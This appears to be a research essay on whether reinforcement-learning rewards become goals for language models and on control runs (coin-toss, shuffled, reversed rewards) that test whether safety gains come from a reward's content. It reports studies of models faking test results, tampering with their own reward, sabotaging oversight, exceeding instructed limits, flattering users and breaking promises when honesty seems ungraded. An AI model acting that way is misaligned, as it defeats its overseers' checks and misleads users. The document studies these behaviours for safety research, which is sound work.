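Turner's main example is a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby. Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to go for pizza but not noticeably more inclined to seek reward itself. Turner applies the same reasoning to a machine whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led the machine to do that. He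 proposes calling the reward a "cognition-updater", since "reward" suggests something the machine would like to have.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects, and the reward alone does not determine whether the system will pursue reward or red objects elsewhere. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim for fitness.

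The random-reward experiments fit this picture of what an update does, since training on random rewards can make an already common behaviour almost universal. But a random reward gives the model nothing to pursue, so these experiments are no evidence about whether an informative reward might also become a goal.

By 2025, language models were often caught cheating on their tasks, for instance by writing programs that returned the expected test results without doing the computation. Readers asked Turner whether this reward hacking had refuted him. He replied that the term covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way of satisfying the test. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward itself, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. Turner's essay was about reward optimization, and he argues that nearly all the observed cases are specification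 gaming. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model step by step towards altering its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

The distinction is sound, but the evidence covers only part of what Turner claims. Tampering is just one way of pursuing reward. A model could also choose ordinary actions because it expects them to score well, and Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for this, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. A model that mentions reward in its written reasoning may only be using the word loosely to mean doing well. Turner has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that a system could not come to seek reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. Language models have read about reward during pretraining, so they may have thoughts about it from the start, which training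 could strengthen. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

The best objection, from the LessWrong discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, concerns the difference between a training algorithm and the system it produces. One contributor describes a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left, just as Turner would expect. A second network, which has a memory, is trained the same way, but it sees the rewards it has received so far, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. When the reward moves, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches, even though its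 parameters are frozen. The algorithm only strengthened whatever came before reward, but in this case that was a procedure for finding out where the reward is.

The example shows that we can't draw general conclusions about what trained systems will pursue from how these algorithms work, but it doesn't show that a language model pursues reward. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Pulling levers can't reveal such a preference, because the only task is to get the payout. The contributor also notes that a one-line rule that changes levers when recent rewards are too low could replace the network and use far less computation, and few people would say that such a rule wants anything.

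The network with a memory learned to track reward when it could see its past rewards and their source kept moving, so that no fixed habit would have worked. A language model that answers a single mathematics problem in training meets neither condition, because the score goes to the optimizer and never appears in the text that the model reads. When a model is trained to write programs, run them against tests and try again, it can read test results that stand in for the reward, and what it takes to pass changes from task to task. Such training could plausibly produce a model that pursues passing the tests, rather than the working program that the designer wanted or the reward signal itself.

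## Whether safety behaviours depend on what is rewarded

Developers use the same algorithms for mathematics and safety, but the argument about alignment training matters in practice only if safety behaviours also change when the reward carries no information about safety. Refusal may be one such behaviour. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests, often in stock phrases made of highly probable tokens. If Shao and colleagues are right about clipping, random rewards should make these responses more common. Misleading results are most likely when the training run is short, because an informative reward has had little time to outperform a random one, and when researchers test only one model family, whose habits may happen to suit the task.

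The comparison with mathematics is less convincing when safe behaviour is rare, because random rewards do not reliably elicit it. It is weaker still when behaving safely earns less reward than the alternative. The task reward then discourages safe behaviour, so if a model becomes safer anyway, something else in its training is probably the cause.

### Random rewards and refusals

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, directly tested how random rewards affect refusals, as a side experiment in a study of another reward. Their main method rewards a model for confidence, measured as the negative of the next-token distribution's entropy, averaged over the whole response. They trained models with GRPO on 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset, without labels marking which responses were safe. They then tried 20 kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to trick a model into answering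 a harmful request) and measured the share of attacks that failed.

To check that confidence was what mattered, they repeated the training with a reward for low perplexity, a reward for high entropy (the opposite of the main reward) and a random reward. The table gives the results in percent. HumanEval is a programming test, and BBH is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Model | Reward | Attacks resisted | MATH-500 | HumanEval | BBH |
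|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None (before training) | 84.3 | 49.0 | 59.1 | 70.9 |
| | Random | 85.2 | 48.6 | 58.5 | 70.1 |
| | Confidence | 99.1 | 51.2 | 61.0 | 71.3 |
| | Low perplexity | 98.7 | 50.8 | 60.3 | 71.6 |
| | Confidence reversed | 72.1 | 45.3 | 54.9 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None (before training) | 84.7 | 66.3 | 51.8 | 30.4 |
| | Random | 84.9 | 60.7 | 51.5 | 30.2 |
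| | Confidence | 98.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 31.1 |
| | Low perplexity | 97.6 | 65.5 | 53.4 | 30.8 |
| | Confidence reversed | 76.3 | 56.2 | 48.2 | 28.9 |

Random rewards raised resistance to attacks by 0.9 points in Llama and 0.2 in Qwen, while confidence rewards raised it by 14.8 and 14.0. The training effect was therefore close to zero, and the content effect was about 14 points in both models. The reversed reward lowered resistance by 12.2 and 8.4 points. This is evidence against the idea that the optimizer just favoured common responses, which should have moved resistance in the same direction under both the confidence and reversed rewards.

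When a random-reward run leaves a model's resistance to attacks unchanged, the run may have barely changed the model at all. The MATH-500 scores help to check this. Qwen solved 28 fewer of the 500 problems after its random-reward run, so the run probably altered the model without affecting its resistance to attacks. Llama's score fell by only 0.4 points, so its run may have done very little.

Scores on HumanEval and BBH fell by less than a point with random rewards and by 1.5 to 4.2 points with the reversed reward. They rose slightly with the confidence reward, so the extra safety did not come with a loss of these abilities. But none of the tests measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and the researchers report that models trained for confidence grew more conservative over time and occasionally refused such requests. With a weaker penalty on drift, resistance reached 99.7 percent,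 but the BBH score fell by 5.6 points.

These results count against the simplest form of the worry, that noise makes any common behaviour more common, but they don't settle whether this happens in other set-ups. Guobin Shen's team kept the drift penalty that Shao and colleagues had left out, which may have reduced the effect of noise. The table gives one figure for each reward and doesn't show how results varied between seeds. The training prompts may also have been too easy. If a model already refused nearly all of them, random rewards could only favour one refusal over another.

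### Information about safety without safety labels

A confidence reward works because aligned models are more confident when they refuse. Across 1,000 jailbreak attempts, the average entropy of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.477 for safe responses and 1.161 for harmful ones. The gap is about one standard deviation, so if both sets of values were normally distributed, a randomly chosen refusal would have lower entropy than a randomly chosen harmful response about three times in four.

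Suppose a group has three refusals, each with an entropy of 0.5, and one harmful response with an entropy of 1.2. The rewards are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.2. Each refusal has an advantage of about +0.58, and the harmful response has an advantage of about −1.73. A perfect safety checker that gave 1 to each refusal and 0 to the harmful response would produce the same advantages.

When all four responses are refusals, the checker would score them equally, so the group would contribute nothing to training. The confidence reward still varies slightly between refusals, and dividing by the standard deviation turns those small differences into full-sized advantages. Training therefore continues to favour the most confident refusal, which may be why the method can go too far.

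The reward's content mattered a great deal, although nobody had designed it to measure safety. It tracked safety only because earlier training had made the model confident in its refusals. If a model were instead confident in its harmful answers, the same reward would probably make it less safe.

This complicates the use of a random reward as a check. A developer might train Llama with an expensive safety classifier, see resistance rise to 98 percent, and then get 85 percent with a random reward. The developer could correctly conclude that the reward's content mattered, but not that the classifier was needed, because rewarding confidence does just as well. Conventional training with a separate reward model did less well in this study, reaching 87.8 percent in Llama and 93.0 percent in Qwen.

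### Sycophancy

Brief literature searches on refusal, sycophancy and honesty found only one study with a random-reward run, *Safety Instincts*, though a wider search could well find others. The nearest equivalent for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence, is in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026). That study trained a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, with rewards based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey technique that scores respondents separately on their answer and on their prediction of how others will answer.

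Rewarding only the prediction reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward did. The researchers could not explain this, because the prediction score does not depend on the model's answer. They suggest the prompt may be responsible, since one version tells the model it will be rewarded for answers that are more common than expected, which could discourage it from simply agreeing. The result shows a safety measure improving under a reward that does not depend on the behaviour being measured, although this was not a random-reward run, because the prediction score is not noise.

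The same experiments show how such a measure can mislead. Under that prompt, rewarding only the answer's score lowered measured sycophancy while accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. A model that gives the same answer whatever the user believes scores well on sycophancy even if its answers are poor.

More often, researchers test a safety reward by removing part of it. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split a sycophancy reward into five terms, including resistance to pressure and factual correctness, and report that each term governs a separate behaviour. In *SafeGRPO* (2025), which covers models that read both images and text, removing either of two reward components noticeably lowered safety on every benchmark. Such experiments are good evidence that the removed part contributed something, but they don't show how much of the improvement would have occurred without an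 informative reward.

### When safety costs reward

The confidence reward favoured the safety habit. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Xinjie Shen (2026) built tasks in which the reward and the safe behaviour conflict. In one of them, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) must complete computing jobs using an outside service, and its instructions limit how many requests it can send. Nothing prevents the agent from exceeding the limit, and the extra requests produce more real work and therefore more reward. Shen checked that each task could be completed within its limits, and that breaking them could earn more reward than any approach that kept to them.

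Two training runs started from Qwen3.5-4B and used GRPO. One rewarded only the work done, and the other also subtracted 1 from the reward for any attempt that broke a rule. A penalty makes following the rules the best policy if it exceeds the difference between the highest reward possible when breaking a rule and the highest possible without breaking one. If those rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, for example, any penalty above 0.2 is enough.

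Shen then tested the models on pairs of tasks that were identical except for how many requests the instructions allowed. Each percentage comes from 48 attempts. A score of 1 for real work means the full amount.

| Result | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limit: completed safely | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Tight limit: real work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
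| Wider limit: made lawful use of it | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Wider limit: real work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Safe completion fell from 35 of the 48 attempts to 12 with the task reward alone, and rose to 44 with the penalty. The model usually obeyed the limit before training, so training that only reinforced existing habits would have made it obey more often. Instead, the task reward, which was informative and favoured breaking the limit, overcame that habit. The gap of almost 67 percentage points between the trained models is too large to attribute to the choice of test attempts, though different training seeds could change its size.

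The results under the wider limit help rule out the possibility that the penalty just made the model more cautious in general. A generally cautious model would also hold back when it had permission to send more requests, but the penalised model used that permission more often than the untrained one did. In one pair of tasks, it sent 9 requests under the tight limit and 17 under the wider one, with no violations. Random rewards could conceivably make a model more cautious in general, but it is much harder to see how they would teach it to respond to a change in the rules.

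The harm from the task reward also grew with training. When only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict, rewarded violations on this task were 18.8 percent in an early comparison, but reached 97.9 percent after 128 updates. A short run could have made this mixture look fairly safe.

Some violations appeared on tasks where the untrained model had shown none. These do not necessarily show that training produced new behaviour, because Shen's check made only four attempts on each of nine such tasks. A violation with a 10 percent chance of occurring per attempt would not appear in four attempts about two thirds of the time, so the untrained model may already have been capable of it.

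### Changing the grader

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made a similar comparison with a larger model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model from the o3-mini family on the same kinds of programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that missed changes to the tests meant to check its programs, and by the end of training it was cheating about 80 percent of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat.

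The researchers then looked for bad behaviour outside programming. They gave the models questions that required tools they did not have, and counted how often the models confidently answered anyway. During training, this deception became more common in the copy that cheated and less common in the other. Oversight sabotage, such as removing safety checks that stood in the way of a goal, followed the same pattern. Nothing the two runs shared, including the optimizer and the type of prompt, can by itself explain the difference. Unless the difference was due to chance, it came from what the graders rewarded.

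Bad behaviour did not spread far. Neither copy gave any misaligned answers on the researchers' main test, and the cheating copy was no more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended. The fall in deception under the strict grader is harder to attribute to the reward than the divergence between the copies is. It might come from rewarding honest solutions or simply from more practice at programming, and a run with random rewards on the same tasks would help to tell which.

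In related experiments, the researchers rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate advice or insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. A version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary model. When the researchers instead fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples of bad advice, earlier safety training made little difference. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own responses.

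A model's honesty may also depend on what it thinks is being rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an early and a late checkpoint from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 models on documents about a fictional grader. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty. Others reversed the two. The late checkpoint broke its promises in 9 percent of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, far less often than when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. The early checkpoint's behaviour differed only slightly between the two beliefs.

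This is relevant to whether a model chooses ordinary actions because it expects them to score well, which Turner said nobody could yet test reliably. It also shows how a real content effect could be fragile. A model might learn honesty from an honesty reward and still abandon it when it concludes that nobody is grading honesty.

### How much earlier safety training holds back

The o3-mini results suggest that earlier safety training can protect a model from a bad reward. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied how far this protection extends by training 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half of the users were open to cautious or balanced answers. The other half wanted approval. One of these was an aspiring fashion model who hoped to hear that smoking was a good way to stay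 thin. A separate language model estimated each user's satisfaction, and that estimate was the reward.

A response could earn a high reward without doing harm, for instance by asking the user thoughtful questions. The researchers measured harmful exploitation by how much more a model encouraged or flattered the approval-seeking users than the others.

| Environment | Rank correlation between model size and exploitation |
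|---|---|
| Therapist talking to users with personal problems | −0.84 |
| General chatbot giving advice on risky plans | +0.81 |
| Chatbot answering political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapists and more harmful in the other two roles. When the researchers made the advice chatbot a therapist, the positive correlation between model size and harm disappeared. The correlation approached the therapy result only after they also stated explicitly that users were vulnerable and removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but also to be better at noticing and exploiting subtler signs of vulnerability.

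To test whether size or safety training had kept the larger therapist models from doing much harm, the researchers trained two seven-billion-parameter models that had never had chat training. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size did little harm. The researchers credit safety training, but chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions and play a role, which could also explain the difference. They made this comparison only in the therapy environment, so the reversal across environments has been shown for size and capability but not for safety training.

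Initial good behaviour was also a poor guide to behaviour after training. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began with no measurable exploitation, but the 4-billion-parameter model later showed more of it than the two smallest models. A developer cannot assume that a model that starts out safe will stay safe when trained on a new reward.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when a reward directly opposes earlier safety training. They trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a set of written rules that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded both these models and the original for answering harmful requests, but only when the requests were disguised as mathematics problems. In the original model, the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training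 steps. The models trained on the constitution had reached 60 percent by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original.

When the researchers repeated the constitutional training without the rule against harm, the resulting model resisted for about as long. The delay in the damage therefore did not come specifically from the content of that rule. Without this extra run, it would have been natural to credit the rule, the same mistake as crediting the reward for the gains in the coin-toss experiments in mathematics.

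### Losing safety through harmless training

Losses of safety need the same scrutiny as gains. Refusals weaken even after fine-tuning on data with nothing harmful in it, so when a model refuses less after training on harmful examples, their harmful content may not be the cause. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attacks on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded more often after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code, which the researchers treat as forgetting. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass through a general instruction dataset substantially raised the harmfulness of three models from the Llama and Qwen families.

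*RefusalGuard* (2026) compares fine-tuning on school mathematics with fine-tuning on harmful data. The mathematics data considerably weakened the safety of a Gemma model and a Llama model, though less than the harmful data did. Some of the damage after harmful fine-tuning might therefore have occurred with harmless data too, and only the additional damage can be attributed to the harmful content.

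Harmless data differ from random rewards because they usually consist of requests followed by helpful answers. According to *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on such data leaves a model's ability to recognise harm intact but makes it more compliant in general. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar rise in compliance after training on mathematical reasoning, and finds that the model's internal measure of how harmful a request was also fell as the model reasoned towards answering. In both cases, the data plausibly taught the model something relevant to refusal without mentioning harm.

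All of these studies used supervised fine-tuning. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared it with RLVR and concluded that RLVR on mathematics or code preserves safety. Averaged over five sets of harmful prompts, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 after supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on the largest set, which has 1,000 prompts.

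| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
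| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |

RLVR did much less damage than supervised training to the same 32-billion-parameter model, although the supervised models also learned from different data. Average harmfulness on this set fell across the six RLVR models, but four of them became more harmful, including all three that started from instruction-tuned versions. Most of those increases are small enough to be due to chance, but the rise from 9.9 to 15.7 percent probably isn't. The average fell because of the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rarely refused even before RLVR.

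Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect safety to survive. Let s be the safety of a response and g its chance of being correct. Let β be the strength of the drift penalty and w = exp(g/β). For the ideal policy under RLVR with that penalty, the change in average safety is at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

where the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's responses to a prompt. If safe responses are neither more nor less likely than unsafe ones to be correct, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same.

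The theorem describes an ideal endpoint, which actual training may not reach. It treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters to respond to mathematics problems and harmful requests. The theorem also implies that random rewards should change nothing, because every response has the same expected reward, so w is constant and the ideal policy is the starting model. Yet the coin-toss runs changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B considerably.

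That model also has the most suggestive safety result in the table. Rewards for correct mathematics don't depend on whether a response is harmful, yet the model's rate of harmful responses fell by 10 points in one run and almost 25 in the other. The change may be smaller than it looks, because a second automatic judge, which scores harm from 0 to 4, recorded a drop from 2.90 to only 2.86 and 2.76 in the two runs. None of these models was trained on random rewards, so it is also unclear whether the mathematical content of the reward contributed to the fall. But if a developer had added a safety reward to the same run and used only the first judge, the fall would have looked like an effect of that reward.

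## Control runs that separate the reward from the training

Suppose a developer wants a model to stop lying about failed tasks. When an upload fails, for example, the model sometimes tells the user that it worked. A classifier gives each response a reward of 1 for an honest report and 0 for a false one. After GRPO training, false reports in test scenarios fall from 20 to 5 percent, and the developer announces that the safety reward reduced deception. That may be true, but several other causes would produce the same drop. The developer can test for most of them with one extra prompt and six extra training runs.

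### The runs

The easiest comparison requires no training. The developer repeats the test on the starting model with a better prompt, such as one that tells it to check each tool's result before reporting on it. If false reports fall to 5 percent, the model could already report honestly, and the original test understated that ability. The developer should also test the trained model with the new prompt. Otherwise, the starting model would have the advantage of a better prompt.

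In a constant-reward run, every response gets the same score, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The rest of the training code runs as before. If false reports still become rarer, the cause must be some other part of the training objective, such as a penalty on length or on drift from the starting model.

A coin-toss run replaces the classifier with a coin toss and keeps the same prompts, optimizer, group size and number of steps. The coin carries no information about which responses are honest, by the theorem of Mao and colleagues. The average result over many such runs therefore shows what the rest of the training does without that information, whether through clipping, drift or the choice of prompts.

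In a shuffled run, the classifier scores the responses as usual, and a program then redistributes the scores at random within each group. A group with 13 honest responses still receives 13 ones and three zeros, but the ones can go to any of the 16 responses. This run keeps more of the original training than a run with coin-toss rewards does, as the next part explains.

A reversed reward gives 1 for a false report and 0 for an honest one, so each advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. If false reports still become rarer, something the two runs share must outweigh the reward. The reversed reward carries as much information as the original, so the gap between the two runs is roughly twice the effect of that information. The average of their changes roughly estimates the effect of what they share. In the Safety Instincts runs on Llama, resistance to attacks changed by +14.8 and −12.2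 points, which average to +1.3, close to the +0.9 that random rewards produced. A reversed run deliberately trains a model to deceive, so the developer should keep that model away from users and from tools that could do damage.

A control run with a different informative reward tests whether the classifier was needed. The developer could replace the classifier with a simple rule that checks whether the response repeats the tool's error message. If the rule works equally well, information about honesty may have mattered, but supplying it didn't require a classifier.

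Finally, the developer can save the high-scoring responses from the original run and fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. Unlike reinforcement learning, this doesn't push the model away from low-scoring responses or train it on new responses that it writes as it changes. If imitation works as well as the original run, good examples were enough to produce the gain. The reward could still have contributed, because the classifier chose the examples. To measure how much that choice mattered, the developer can fine-tune two more copies on the starting model's own responses, one on the highest-scoring and the other on a random selection.

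### Matching the number of updates

Replacing the reward with a coin toss removes the information it carries, but it may also change how many groups of responses produce an update. If 95 percent of the model's responses to the training prompts are already honest, then in about 44 percent of groups of 16, every response gets the same score and the group produces no update, as in the earlier mathematics example. A fair coin almost never gives a whole group the same score. The original run therefore learns from about 56 percent of its groups, and the control from nearly all of them.

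The mismatch is worse with smaller groups.

| Group size | Groups that produce an update, real reward | Groups that produce an update, fair coin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% | 87.5% | 4.7 |
| 8 | 33.7% | 99.2% | 2.9 |
| 16 | 56.0% | over 99.9% | 1.8 |

The additional groups are as strong as the others, because dividing by the standard deviation gives every group with mixed scores an average squared advantage of 1, whatever the mixture. The control therefore has more opportunity than the original run to drift and to damage the model. If false reports stay at 20 percent anyway, that makes the result more convincing. If they fall, the developer can reasonably object that the control received almost twice as much training.

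A coin that gives a reward 95 percent of the time leaves 44 percent of groups unanimous, but this matches a real reward with the same average only if every prompt is equally hard. If the model is always honest on half the prompts and honest 90 percent of the time on the rest, the average is still 95 percent, but the real reward produces updates in only 41 percent of groups, compared with 56 percent for the coin.

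Shuffling avoids this problem because it uses each group's own scores. Take a group with 15 honest responses and one false report. The original run gives the false report an advantage of −3.87 and each honest response +0.26. The shuffled run assigns the same 16 numbers at random, so 15 times out of 16 the large negative one goes to an honest response. The number of updates and the sizes of the advantages stay the same. A fair coin would not match those sizes, because a typical group would have about eight responses near +1 and eight near −1.

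Shuffled scores still carry information about how many responses in a group were honest, though not which ones, and they confine training to prompts on which the model is inconsistent. Each response has an expected advantage of zero, so the classifier cannot steer the optimizer towards honesty. But it does select which prompts affect training, and the theorem about coin tosses does not cover a reward that depends on a classifier in this way. Running both controls helps to show whether that selection has an effect of its own.

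The match also holds only at the start. If the original model reaches 99 percent honesty on the training prompts, only 15 percent of its groups still produce updates, while a shuffled run that stays at 95 percent still updates on 56 percent. Psychologists who study animal learning address this problem with a yoked control, in which one animal receives rewards on the schedule that another animal earned. A developer can do the same by recording how many rewards of 1 each group received in the original run, then assigning that many at random within the control run's group for the same prompt at the same step.

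### How many seeds

Random-reward runs can produce very different results, as the OLMo-2 experiments showed, so a single control run is weak evidence. If half of all random-reward runs would make the model more honest, a single run has a 50 percent chance of showing no gain. The chance that none of the runs shows a gain is 6.25 percent with four runs and 0.4 percent with eight.

Mao and colleagues calculate that if none of eight runs rises, the result is still compatible with a true success rate as high as 37 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. This makes a common effect unlikely but doesn't rule out an occasional one.

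Eight runs with random rewards were too few to measure the effect of training on OLMo-2 precisely, but the experiment still shows that the reward's content mattered. At the checkpoint where random rewards helped most, the average gain over the eight runs was 26.8 points, but the scores varied so much that a conventional 95 percent interval for that average runs from about −1 to 54 points. The four runs with correct rewards all finished between 98.5 and 100 percent, and the 59-point gap between their average and the random-reward average is much larger than its uncertainty.

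The correct reward needs several seeds too. After another 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the four runs with correct rewards ended at 22.5, 25.5, 26.5 and 90.5 percent, and two of the eight runs with random rewards ended at 55 and 78 percent. Of the 32 possible pairings of a correct-reward run with a random-reward run, the random-reward run scored higher in 6.

The sample size for the statistical comparison is the number of training runs. Testing each model on 200 more questions measures those models more precisely, but it doesn't show how a run with another seed would have turned out. Mao and colleagues compare paired runs by calculating how often randomly swapping the labels within pairs would produce a difference at least as large. With four pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give is 12.5 percent, however large the difference. It takes six pairs to get below 5 percent.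 *Exploration vs Exploitation* also averages its comparison of models over six runs.

### Choosing the best checkpoint or seed

Developers commonly save a model at several points in training and keep the version that scores best. In a control run with random rewards, choosing by score brings back information about performance that the rewards were meant to exclude, and it can make random rewards look much more effective than they are. Among the random-reward runs from OLMo-2's mid-training checkpoints, more than twice as many reached 50 percent at some point as were still at that level at the end.

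Selecting runs by the same rule for every reward can still make the comparison unfair, because selection helps most where results vary most. At the checkpoint where random rewards helped most, the best run scored 100 percent with the real reward and 77.5 percent with random rewards, so comparing only the best runs shrinks the apparent effect of the reward's content from 59 points to 22.5. A developer who instead compares the best run with the real reward to an average control will overstate the effect.

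The choice of settings can leak information into the main experiment. Mao and colleagues chose their learning rate and the strength of one auxiliary term based on accuracy in an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs. The rewards in the later runs were still fair coin flips, but the settings had already worked in the sweep, and the gains might have been smaller with settings chosen blindly. Safety training is more likely to have the opposite problem. A developer usually tunes the settings for the real reward and then reuses them for the control, so the control may gain less than it would with settings tuned for it.

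The developer should fix the settings, the number of seeds and the final training step in advance, and report every run at that step. If the developer must choose a checkpoint, they should use one set of scenarios to choose it and report its score on a different set.

### Signals left in the training code

Removing the safety score can leave other preferences in the objective. Suppose the developer also subtracts 0.0001 from the reward for each token, to discourage rambling. One response admits in 20 tokens that the upload failed, and three others falsely report success in 200, 220 and 240 tokens. With a constant safety score, their rewards differ only by the length penalty, but dividing by the standard deviation turns these tiny differences into advantages of ordinary size. The honest response gets about +1.71 and the false ones get −0.34, −0.57 and −0.80, so the model would learn to admit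 failure because admissions are short.

A coin-toss run that keeps the length penalty would show some of this effect, but the coin toss creates much larger differences in reward, which would mostly hide it. A constant-reward run shows it clearly. Every comparison should keep the penalty if the developer wants to credit only the classifier, but the control should remove it if the claim is about the whole reward.

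Terms meant to prevent drift need the same check. The auxiliary term in the OLMo-2 scan makes whatever the model has just written slightly less probable. It looks like a penalty for departing from a reference model, but Mao and colleagues point out that the reference values don't affect its gradient. The term's effects would cancel on average if the model sampled from its full distribution and the code weighted response lengths suitably. In the experiments, however, the model sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up about 95 percent of the probability, so on average the term shifts probability from those tokens to the rare ones. The term's strength was 0.01 in the random-reward runs and zero in the correct-reward runs, so the gap between their results includes its effect. A constant-reward run at 0.01 would measure that effect alone.

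A control run with constant reward can exaggerate the effect of a leftover training signal. AdamW, the usual optimizer, divides each step by a measure of the gradient's recent size, so when the reward contributes nothing, a weak leftover term can move the model almost as far as a strong signal would. A change under constant reward proves that a leftover signal exists, but it is a poor guide to how much that signal contributed to the original run.

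### What to match and what to report

The control should copy everything that the developer sets before training: the starting model, the prompts and their order, the group size, the learning rate, the clipping limits, and the number of updates per batch. It is better to report quantities that training itself changes, such as policy entropy, than to match them across runs. A reward can work partly by making the model more certain, so stopping each run at the same entropy might remove part of the effect under study.

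Distance from the starting model helps to interpret a control that shows no change in behaviour. It can be measured by how differently the trained and starting models predict the same texts or, more crudely, by the size of the parameter changes. When Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2 on prompts of pure random tokens, its arithmetic score hardly moved. By their measure, its parameters changed slightly more (2.30 against 2.10) than in the runs that kept the maths instruction and produced large swings in the score. Training had clearly altered the model, though in ways that the test did not detect. If the distance had been close to zero, the flat score would have meant only that training had barely changed the model.

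Entropy shows whether a model has become more repetitive or more erratic, but it can't be used to measure success, since *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports accuracy gains with both rising and falling entropy. Response length matters because admissions and refusals tend to be short. If the real reward and the control both cut the average response from 200 tokens to 40, the developer should compare honesty among responses of similar length.

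Researchers should repeat the comparison in at least one other model family. A content effect in Qwen shows only that the content of that reward matters in Qwen. The results in mathematics give little reason to expect either the training effect or the content effect to be the same in Llama.

### Reading the results

In the table, "noise" means coin-toss or shuffled rewards, and "improves" means false reports become rarer. Each reading assumes the runs used enough random seeds to distinguish a pattern from chance.

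| Pattern | Most likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model does as well with a good prompt | Training was not needed for the behaviour on this test | Whether training makes the behaviour hold under other prompts |
| The real reward improves, noise changes nothing | The reward's content caused the improvement | Whether the noise runs moved the model at all |
| Both improve equally | The test shows no content effect | Speed of improvement, and whether both reached a ceiling |
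| Both improve, the real reward by more | Training and content each contributed | The size of both effects, with their spread |
| The real reward improves, noise makes the model worse | The content effect is larger than the visible gain | Whether noise damaged the model in general |
| Constant reward improves | Another term in the objective favours the behaviour | Length, drift and entropy terms |
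| Coin tosses improve, shuffled rewards do not | The coin-toss gain depends on the additional groups or on the sizes of the advantages | A yoked control |
| The real and reversed rewards both improve | Something the runs share outweighs the direction of the reward | Prompts, response format and the scoring program |
| A rival reward improves as much | This design has no demonstrated advantage | Cost, side effects and harder tests |
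| Imitating the high-scoring responses improves as much | Examples were enough, and reinforcement learning was not needed | Whether a random selection of responses also works |
| Noise improves safety while general ability collapses | The model is too damaged to misbehave | Ordinary tasks that the starting model could do |

Several patterns can occur together. For instance, if a random reward and a rival reward both do as well as the real one, the tie between the rival and real rewards is no evidence that the content of either was useful.

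### RUBAS

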